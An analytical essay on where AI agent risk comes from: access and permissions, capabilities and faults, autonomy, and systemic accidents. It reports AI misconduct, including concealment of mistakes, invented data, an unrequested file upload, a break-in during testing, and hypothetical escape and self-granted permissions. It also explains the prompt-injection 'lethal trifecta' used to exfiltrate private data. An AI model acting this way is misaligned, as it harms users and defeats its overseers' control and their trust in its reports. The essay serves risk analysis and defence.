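*Deployment context* is a system's intended use and the specific environment in which it operates. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the army choose targets. Organisations should first decide whether a context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone has time to respond. The main candidates are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Organisations should then examine how a failure might spread between connected systems. They should reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

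*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its environment, such as an internet connection. For each one, an organisation should ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it would allow, and restrict it as far as possible.

*Permissions* are the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through its affordances. A system may be able to open a social media site without having permission to post there, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, and they want organisations to treat reduced oversight as a drawback of each extra permission. For example, a system with permission to run any code can act without its user's knowledge.

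They would have organisations repeat these checks at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

The framework is practical, but it still depends on how capable the system is. Nobody can list "every action" that a web browser or a code interpreter makes possible, and a reviewer who tries will think of what a system of roughly known ability might do. A stronger model can do more with the same browser. Limits therefore work best on narrow tools, such as one that can only add a note to an order.

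Stix and colleagues don't claim that access is the ultimate source of danger either. They compare a world that has given very capable systems broad access to a powder keg, which either a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction could set off. Because they doubt that anyone can rule out malfunctions in advance, they expect such a world to remain dangerous even if researchers solve misalignment. This is a good reason to limit access first, but it doesn't establish how much of the danger would remain if access stayed broad and the systems became more reliable.

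### Harmless permissions that combine

Least privilege is usually applied one permission at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations like the one that let the database agent share the customer list with suppliers. Willison (2025), a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", describes the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can write, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

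The danger arises because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a web page or email as one stream, and can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. An outsider can therefore plant an instruction in something the agent will read, and the agent may follow it by fetching private data and sending it out. This attack fails if the agent has no access to private data, reads nothing that outsiders have written, or can't communicate outwards.

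The database agent could easily acquire all three, since it reads customer records, reads the comment fields that customers fill in, and emails invoices. An employee who reviewed these permissions separately would probably approve each one. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an employee who reviews permissions one at a time examines none of these combinations.

Software suppliers have usually responded to such attacks by closing the route the data took out. Willison points out that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool gives an agent all the access such an attack needs, as GitHub's official connector did. It could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code and publish proposed changes.

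Least privilege may not break up the combination, because the agent's job may need all of it. An agent that answers customers' questions by email has to read the emails, look up the orders and reply. The company can instead limit which data the agent can see. OWASP recommends that an agent acting for a particular user have only that user's permissions. If the agent can see only the orders of the verified customer it is answering, a hostile email can extract little that its sender couldn't already see.

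It can also cut one of the three permissions entirely, which Willison considers the only reliable defence. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his blog, he welcomes Lockdown Mode, a setting that OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in June 2026. It uses fixed rules, rather than an AI model's judgement, to limit the outbound requests through which data could escape. Hostile instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. In the database example, blocking outgoing messages would stop the theft of customer records but not their deletion.

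A more reliable model might make such cuts unnecessary. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of auto mode, which lets its coding agent act without asking the user to approve each action. An outside evaluator made 720 attempts at prompt injection across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker can keep looking for a scenario that nobody tested. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would still rather run agents that lack the data and tools to do harm.

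### How much access companies grant

Limits can bound the worst case only if people set them, and surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies don't. The security vendor Netskope (2026) found that agents could write to collaboration tools at 53% of respondents' organisations. Only 6% of respondents said they could see all of their organisation's AI pipeline. In a survey by Teleport, a company that sells access controls, 70% said AI had more access than a person in the same role, according to the press release republished by ohsem.me (2026).

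Teleport (2026), which interviewed 205 security and platform leaders, also reports that companies whose AI systems have excessive permissions suffer 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that enforce least privilege. Digitalisation World's *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* gives the two incident rates as 76% and 17%. Greenberg's *Over-priviledged AI Systems Driving Security Incidents* quotes what Teleport's chief executive, Ev Kontsevoy, concluded from the data: "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it."

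The survey can't support that conclusion, because nobody changed the permissions while keeping everything else the same. A company that enforces least privilege probably takes more care in other ways, and may also require approval for more of its agents' actions. After an incident, managers may be more inclined to decide that the system had too many permissions. Teleport also defined its subject very broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* lists compliance automation and incident detection alongside agents. The survey also compares how common incidents are, whereas the argument from access is mainly about how bad an incident can get. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it was reported by a company that sells the remedy.

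A larger survey suggests why access stays broad. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most thought it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every danger. Yet when they chose their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. The article doesn't identify the survey's sponsor, but the only outside expert it quotes is Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio. He says companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt useful work, so they plan to tighten its permissions later and rarely do.

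### Jobs that need dangerous access

Some of this access is granted carelessly, but some of it is necessary. For example, an agent needs permission to delete customer records in order to remove duplicates. Stix and colleagues accept that limits on access also limit usefulness, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access as systems improve. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode removes some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

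Narrowing an agent's permissions can often reduce the worst-case damage without stopping its work. For example, the database might let the agent mark a record as deleted but keep the original for a month. It might also cap deletions at 50 a day. If staff check the results every week, an agent working without approval can wrongly delete at most 350 records before someone looks. OWASP recommends such rate limits to reduce damage, but notes that they don't prevent the wrong action itself. Willison similarly advises that any passwords a coding agent can see should belong to accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits.

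These methods suit harm that builds up in small pieces, but they help much less where one permitted action can do most of the damage. Suppose the company wants the agent to reorganise the whole live database. The agent must be able to change every table, and a single bad command could corrupt them all. The company can keep a backup beyond the agent's reach, which turns a permanent loss into a few days without service. If it can't accept those few days, W(x) is still too high, and the company can't decide whether to go ahead without considering how likely this agent is to get the job wrong.

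### Access that grows through agents and people

Even a well-chosen limit holds only if the system can't change it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever open a certain file, we must check whether he has access now, but also whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. An AI agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords is in O'Hara's position, because, as Stix and colleagues point out, it can give itself resources or more powerful permissions. (Whether agents also break through limits that they have no permission to change is a separate question.)

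Access can also spread when one agent passes work to another. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief of the vendor Immuta, argues that an agent should hand over only the access the task requires, and only until the task is finished. He also thinks an agent should not inherit all of its user's permissions, because it may use them in ways nobody foresaw when granting them. An employee with permission to see every salary in the company might never look, but an agent searching for relevant information might open the salary file.

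The access a system gains through people is the hardest to block. A system that can only write text has almost no access of its own, but it can affect the world through readers who have much more. Zheng and colleagues' system for reviewing oil-field reports can't operate a well, but an engineer who believes a wrong figure may send the wrong equipment down one. This could happen without any persuasion or hidden goal. Stix and colleagues worry about more advanced systems that would manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further tools and permissions. They think it plausible that such systems could eventually persuade or compel people on a scale that defeats their framework.

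This challenges the argument's first two steps. If "reach" means only the tools and permissions that people have connected, a text-only system can harm things beyond its reach. If "reach" also includes whatever readers will do on the system's advice, people can't set it by editing a list of permissions alone, because it also depends on how convincing the system is and how carefully readers check what it tells them. Being convincing is a capability, so people can't fully bound the worst case without knowing something about the model.

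Ordinary controls still help with the cases that are likely today. The company can make sure the administrator who grants permissions isn't waiting for the agent to finish the job, and that she can check its reasons against something the agent didn't write. If the agent says it needs to delete files because the disk is full, she can check how much space is left on the disk.

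## The view that capabilities and faults are the danger

Limiting access doesn't remove all the danger, because some jobs need dangerous access and a persuasive system may get its readers to do what it isn't permitted to do. The outcome then depends on the system itself. Some people think the danger lies in the ways AI systems are already known to go wrong. Others think it lies in their capabilities, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built their safety rules around that idea.

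### Familiar faults and careless users

One defence of this view uses stories about four imagined AI systems in 2028. The stories require no new kind of machine, only familiar faults and people who are careless or malicious in familiar ways.

| System | What people ask for | What it does | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading model at a financial firm | Trade for profit, using only the money the firm allots it | It trades ahead of the firm's own customers and exploits inside information. Both are illegal, but the firm's data makes them profitable. | Staff may review the trades, but they can't follow its reasoning and look only for obvious offences. |
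| A planner for a criminal group | Plan how to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner, keep the project secret and present the plan before acting | As a trial run, it gets contractors to abduct a stranger by telling them it's a surprise party. | The group never learns of the trial. It drops the plan and erases the logs, and the victim stays locked in. |
| A half-trained model in a laboratory | Build an autonomous version of itself, as a safety test | It hides a copy, which later escapes. The copy reasons that autonomous AI is widely illegal, so it must be malevolent, and acts accordingly. | The testers see no further activity and report that the attempt failed. |
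| A system meant to be self-aware | Choose its own goals | It earns its own money, builds models to supervise itself and ends up controlling most of the world's capital. | Its builders approve the self-supervision, and their company earns too much from the system for them to object. |

The trader pursues the profit it was built to pursue, the planner behaves like an over-eager subordinate, and the other two systems do roughly what people told them to do. None of them rebels. On this view, known faults and incautious use are enough to create autonomy, and the concept of autonomy is mostly a distraction when people argue about whether a disaster was misuse or a "real" AI risk. The planner's case could be argued either way, because its owners are criminals but never ordered the abduction.

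The same difficulty arises in real classifications. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them partly by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm. About 21% of the coded risks went into a category for causes that were unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. This figure describes how authors write about risks, not how often accidents have mixed causes, but it suggests that harms are often hard to classify as either misuse or malfunction.

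The conclusion is only about whether the word "autonomous" helps to classify a disaster, not whether removing approval makes the disaster more likely.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

The trading model's fault is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying instructions or a scoring rule in a way that defeats their purpose. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a real case. A user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names and ID numbers of lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. The model found the right answer by running code, but its instructions also required a citation from the browser. To have something to cite, it uploaded a file to the internet without asking the user. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the incident to October 2025, when OpenAI was testing whether the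 model could cite publicly available data.

A citation is meant to let readers check an answer against an independent source, and a page that the model has just put online itself isn't independent. Publishing the file did little harm because it was about lakes, but if the database agent published customer records in order to cite them, it would cause a data breach.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. Models should now work out what users and developers intend instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI conceded that current models don't fully do this. Even a model that did could guess wrong about what its user wanted.

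The other fault that Bengio and colleagues warn of is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns the wrong goal even from a perfect specification. The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a simple platform video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles well, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The reward was already correct, so improving it would not have helped. The agent needed training levels with the coin in other places.

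The database agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the newer of two duplicate records was the correct one in all its training examples. It might learn to delete the older record rather than the incorrect one. It would then pass every test on similar data, but would delete a good record the first time a customer mistyped a new address.

The two faults are harder to tell apart in language models. IT-Online reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, many copies of the model wrote summaries for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Some of the summaries said to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. The training may have rewarded answers that merely looked complete, in which case this was specification gaming. Or it may have rewarded honest success, and the model learned to look successful instead. Nobody can test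 which explanation is right without knowing exactly what the training rewarded. The incident is good evidence that faults of this kind persist in recent models, but it doesn't show which one OpenAI would have to fix.

### Whether missing oversight does the damage

A critic of the four stories can point to the last column of the table, which shows that in every story people have lost sight of what the system is doing. The same faults would do much less harm if a competent person were checking. For instance, a compliance officer who understood the trading strategy would have stopped it on the first day. On this reading, the stories show the danger of unsupervised systems, and the faults matter only because nobody is there to catch them.

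The best reply is that most of these people did not set out to give up control. The criminal group even had a rule that the system must present its plan for approval before carrying it out. But the system treated the abduction as part of the planning, so it never asked for approval. The financial firm may have had someone looking at the trades every day. In both stories, people nominally supervised the system, but its faults or opacity made the supervision useless, so keeping the approval rule would not have made either the group or the firm safer.

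The reply is right about where the independence came from, but it doesn't show that independence is harmless. If a fault does damage by freeing a system from supervision, better supervision would still prevent the damage. The reply also doesn't fit the fourth story, in which the builders asked for independence outright. And the stories aren't evidence of how often real checks fail, because their author decided that every check would fail.

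### Measuring what a model can do

Developers can repair the faults they find, but they can't count on finding all of them before release. They can still try to find out how much damage a model would be able to do if it did go wrong. This is the second position, and it works like the argument from access, with ability in place of reach. If V(c) is the greatest harm that a system with capability c could do, whatever its access and faults, then

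H(a, c, x, f) ≤ V(c).

A company could use this bound without knowing what its staff will later connect to the model. That makes the bound attractive to developers, who have to decide whether to release a model before they know how thousands of customers will use it.

But capability is harder to establish than access. A company can look up an agent's permissions, but it has to infer capability from tests, which may miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A lower bound on capability doesn't limit how much harm the model could do. If the database agent fails every test of breaking into protected systems but would have succeeded with a better prompt, the company's estimate of V(c) is too low and the guarantee no longer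 holds.

Stix and colleagues set capability aside for a related reason, since researchers disagree about which capabilities matter and at what level. The large developers still set capability thresholds, and at first they tried to measure autonomy, among other things.

### Autonomy in developers' safety rules

The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023) set rules for when a model was too dangerous to release or to develop further. Its four risk categories were cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "model autonomy". OpenAI included autonomy because it would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of its developer's computers, improve itself or acquire resources.

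| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when someone explicitly instructs it to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server, or complete well-specified coding tasks on a simple project |
| High | Carry out open-ended, new machine-learning tasks in a company's working code, as a significant step towards improving itself |
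| Critical | Survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, escape its developer's computers, or do AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards had reduced its risk to medium or lower, and would develop it further only if they had reduced the risk to high or lower.

These levels don't depend on whether a person approves the model's actions. A model that can do varied jobs and rent a server reaches the medium level even if its user makes it ask permission for every action. OpenAI used the name "autonomy" for a category that measured several capabilities together.

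In April 2025, OpenAI separated these abilities into different categories. It made AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, a "tracked category", with thresholds that trigger required safeguards. The rest became two "research categories", which it studies without setting such thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.

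OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the criteria behind the change. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Net new means that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. The last criterion means that the harm would be felt at once or could not feasibly be put right. OpenAI thought self-improvement qualified because it could speed up AI progress in ways that are hard to follow, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. It also noted that self-improvement needs different tests from the other two abilities, and judged that its threat models for those two, which describe how each could lead to severe harm, were not yet mature enough.

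OpenAI concluded that it didn't yet understand the danger of autonomy well enough to set thresholds, not that autonomy was safe. That is an honest reason, but the lack of a good test doesn't make the danger smaller.

Autonomy also kept an indirect role. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it widely uses a model with high cybersecurity capability inside the company, because it worries that such a model, if it also had long-range autonomy, could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it. OpenAI lists several ways to argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm: the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time, or the model lacks the permissions it would need. Although the thresholds measure capability, many of the safeguards work by limiting autonomy or access.

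Google DeepMind also began with autonomy as a separate category in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, but dropped it in the second. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the second version's approach to misalignment as exploratory, with warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively. They explain that the third version, in September 2025, added protocols for misalignment to the levels that cover AI research, because a model able to accelerate AI research to a destabilising degree might also act without direction, and developers would probably build it into their own work. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale use of such models inside the company. An update in April 2026 kept this structure and added lower capability levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks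 sooner.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, similarly required stronger safeguards for any model that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. In October 2024, the company replaced that threshold with one for automating AI research, and made general autonomy a checkpoint that only prompts further testing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) still describes all three companies' frameworks as sets of capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls.

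OpenAI has partly returned to grading models by their autonomy. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework. The Governance Framework's "loss of control" risk category grades a model by its autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. A model in the top tier surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

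OpenAI is also changing its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August 2026 that the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This shows the weakness of the bound V(c) in practice, because OpenAI had used its estimate of a model's capability to decide how closely to watch it. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, which adds about 20% to the computing needed.

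### Harm without autonomy

A capability does no harm by itself. A model that can plan a break-in, for example, is harmless on a sealed computer if nobody reads its output. OpenAI's ratings take this into account. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gave the company's model Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". OpenAI explained that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. The rating describes what Astra could do if somebody gave it those tools and that access.

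The case for measuring capability is strongest in misuse, where the user supplies the harmful intent. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model has high biological or chemical capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can give this help just by answering questions. The model needs almost no autonomy for this, because the user reads every answer and carries out every step. Requiring human approval can't help, because the person approving is the one who wants to do harm. Least privilege doesn't help much either, since the model needs no tools or passwords.

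Controlling who may use the model, and for what, helps. Security engineers usually restrict access in a different sense, by limiting what the model can reach. OpenAI lists three defences against malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests, monitors catch people who get past the refusals, and the developer gives access only to people it trusts. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used the third defence in November 2026, when it released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has begun to fix. It also said the model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The abilities that helped Mozilla would also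 help an attacker, so we can't tell from the "Critical" rating alone whether releasing the model will do more harm than good.

Vetting works only while the developer controls the model. Toh and Jain point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Refusing is a propensity that anyone with the weights can change cheaply, and the capability to help with harmful requests remains. For models with public weights, then, what the model can do is a much better guide to the danger than how it behaved before release.

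Even so, Toh and Jain don't think capability is enough to classify a system. They argue that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks if one acts more autonomously, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. On their scale from 0 to 4, a system at level 0 only responds to prompts, while one at level 3 works for long periods with authority over actions in the outside world. They assert this effect without measuring it, and their level 4 includes acquiring resources, which involves access as well as autonomy. But the mechanism is easy to see for misuse. A fraudster whose agents find victims, write to them and answer their replies can deceive far more people in a day than one who has to prompt a chatbot for every message, even if the underlying model is the same.

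OpenAI has also begun to argue for limits on capability itself. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous AI self-improvement until it can be done safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further and call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such a limit held, it would protect people even from a user who had the weights or an operator who had given the model far too much access. But the limit would apply to everyone, so one strict enough to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks would also deprive Mozilla of the model that found its 81 flaws.

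## The view that the danger lies in the combination

On a fourth view, the danger depends on how autonomy, access, capabilities and faults combine, rather than on any one of them. Limits on capability, limits on access and human approval all prevent some harm, but each achieves little in some circumstances. Approving an agent's commands adds little protection when it works on a copy that staff can rebuild in an afternoon, and withholding passwords from a model does little to stop a criminal who only wants its advice.

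### Damage before anyone can intervene

An early version of this view concerns weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) sets aside law and morality, assumes that such a weapon normally works, and asks what happens when it fails. He defines its *damage potential* as the damage it could then do before a human operator could correct it.

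Damage potential depends partly on *inherent hazard*, what may happen if the system does its task wrongly. A self-driving car is more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also depends on the type of control, which affects how long a failure can continue. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system continues unless someone intervenes, and a fully autonomous one runs when nobody can intervene in time. A household thermostat is fully autonomous in this sense while its owner is out, but it can't do much damage. Speed matters too. Scharre thinks a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only "the illusion of control" if the car is driving itself through dense traffic at highway speed.

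When damage builds up action by action, the total is roughly r × h × t, where r is the number of harmful actions a failing system takes per hour, h is the damage each one does, and t is the number of hours people need to notice and stop it. The total stops growing once nothing is left within the system's reach. If the database agent starts deleting 200 good records an hour at 6 p.m. on Friday, it will have deleted 12,400 by the time staff arrive at 8 a.m. on Monday. An employee who approved its work in hourly batches might wrongly approve the first 200 deletions, then see the result and approve no more. Scharre similarly values the human operator as a fail-safe who may not prevent a failure but can stop it from continuing. A human operator helps much less if the agent's first command erases the whole database.

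Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. All could use the same sensor and targeting software, and he supposes that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | How it attacks | What the fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes. | It can hit a wrong target only if one lies within its narrow view. The operator can then stop firing. |
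| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. | It is likelier to find a wrong target but can destroy only one. Operators may be unable to recall it. |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and asks a person before each strike. | The person may approve one bad strike but can refuse the next. |
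| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and strikes without asking. | It can keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. |

Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon has higher damage potential than an equivalent semi-autonomous one, and that this is "intrinsic to the nature of an autonomous weapon system". But he also says that a weapon's actual damage potential depends on its warhead, ammunition, range and flying time, so autonomy is not the only source of danger. Nobody approves what the missile or the loitering munition does after launch, and the munition is riskier because it can reach more, covering more ground for longer. The two drones give a much cleaner comparison. Approval can prevent at most one strike on a wrong target if the drone carries one missile, and at most eight if it carries eight. Removing approval therefore raises an armed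 drone's damage potential by an amount that depends on its weapons.

Scharre also counts the probability of failure, not just damage potential, as part of risk. He allows that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one that people control. If it failed a tenth as often and did eight times the damage each time, its expected harm would be a fifth lower. But he argues that identical weapons share their flaws. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, while a software fault could turn a whole fleet on friendly forces. (Patriot missile batteries had already shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.) Shared flaws matter if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of failures spread over years, as they probably would in the middle of a battle.

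### Accidents that need no broken part

Scharre takes his explanation of such failures from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two features that Perrow thought made a system prone to accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not understand at the time. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part quickly affects others. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) quotes a definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have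 an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent, which he called a "normal" accident.

At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water couldn't get through. A repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, another valve opened to release steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. According to Scharre, all this happened within 13 seconds. The operators reacted quickly, but they took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one, and they made some mistakes in the meantime.

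So a person in the control room helps only if she has enough time and accurate information. An approval step provides time, a form of what Perrow calls slack, but it loosens the coupling at only one point. Suppose the database agent merges two customers, a billing program charges one of them for both sets of orders, and a nightly job copies the mistake over the only backup. Requiring an employee to approve the merge adds a pause before the billing. The company could also keep a week of backups, which would loosen the coupling without changing the agent's autonomy. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled, and argues that pairing them with human operators would not be enough to prevent unintended harm.

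Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build systems of this kind if an accident would be extremely serious. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning extra safety devices and procedures. Redundancy does add complexity and sometimes causes accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or separate its parts. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Engineers can also protect people without foreseeing every cause of an accident, as they do by equipping ships with lifeboats.

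Dulac and colleagues also reject the idea that an accident requires a component to fail. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals. The software's engineers had been led to expect that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers hadn't accounted for how they would interact.

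For this reason, Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a property of a whole system. The essay *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her as saying that safety "must be controlled at the system level, not the component level". An engineer can examine a valve to find out whether it is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe. Similarly, the database agent might correctly delete a duplicate record, and the billing program, which treats any missing record as a closed account, might then send the customer a final bill. Each program would pass its own tests, so a developer that tests only the model will miss faults like this one, which arise from what a company connects to the model.

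This view is right that safety has to be judged for the combination as a whole, but a company can't use it to decide which part to change. Dulac and colleagues say that talk of an accident's "cause or causes" makes no sense when accidents arise from the whole process. But after an accident, managers have to decide whether to spend money on approval, backups or a better model, and for that they need some idea of how much each would help.

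### The database agent in dollars

Suppose the database agent takes n actions a year, makes a serious error in a share p of them, and has an employee who catches a share q of the errors. If each uncaught error costs L, the expected yearly loss is

H = n × p × (1 − q) × L.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. The agent takes 10,000 actions a year and makes one serious error per 1,000, or ten a year. Approval catches 80% of them, so two take effect, compared with all ten without approval. Each uncaught error costs $1,000 on the test copy and $100,000 on the live system.

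| | Test copy | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each command | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Commands run at once | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

Removing approval multiplies the loss by five in both columns, which adds $8,000 a year on the test copy and $800,000 on the live system. A model that made half as many errors would halve every figure in the table, saving $500,000 in the riskiest set-up and $1,000 in the safest.

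The combination view claims that removing approval does more harm when the agent has more access. This claim could be false, so the view is not trivial, even though almost everything depends on some combination of factors. If the company could restore its live records as cheaply as it rebuilds the test copy, removing approval would add $8,000 in both places. The claim would then be false for this company, and its managers could decide about approval without considering where the agent works.

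### Why autonomy has no fixed share of the harm

The expected loss in the riskiest set-up is $998,000 higher than in the safest. How much of this increase is attributed to autonomy depends on the order in which the company makes two changes, even though either order leaves it with the same agent, access and expected loss. If the company stops requiring an employee to approve the agent's commands while the agent is still on the test copy, and then moves it to the live system, removing approval adds $8,000, or 0.8% of the increase. If the company moves the agent to the live system first, removing approval adds $800,000, or 80% of the increase.

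Most of the increase needs both changes. Removing approval alone adds $8,000, moving to the live system alone adds $198,000, and the remaining $792,000 appears only when the company does both. Splitting that remainder equally, which is the same as averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made, gives autonomy about 40% of the increase. If we count in multiples instead of dollars, removing approval multiplies the loss by five and the move multiplies it by 100, which gives autonomy about 26% on a logarithmic scale. Both rules are consistent, but nothing about the agent or the database makes one of them correct.

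The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one lays all the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. It is equally absurd, he says, to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

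Scientists often respond by asking instead how much of the variation in a population goes with each factor. Lewontin replies that the answer depends on which combinations of factors the population happens to contain. If every company in an industry put its agents on live systems, the differences in expected loss between otherwise identical companies would all come from whether they required approval. In another industry with the same agents, where no company required approval, the differences would all come from whether the agents had access to live systems.

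A survey can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Lewontin points out that one factor may affect the distribution of the other, as when animals with heat-sensitive genes seek out cooler places. Companies may require approval because a system is live. If they required it on every live system and never on test copies, a survey would find that agents with approval lose $200,000 a year and agents without it lose $10,000. Approval would appear to multiply losses by 20, although it cuts them by 80% wherever a company uses it. Teleport's finding about excessive permissions could be wrong in the same way.

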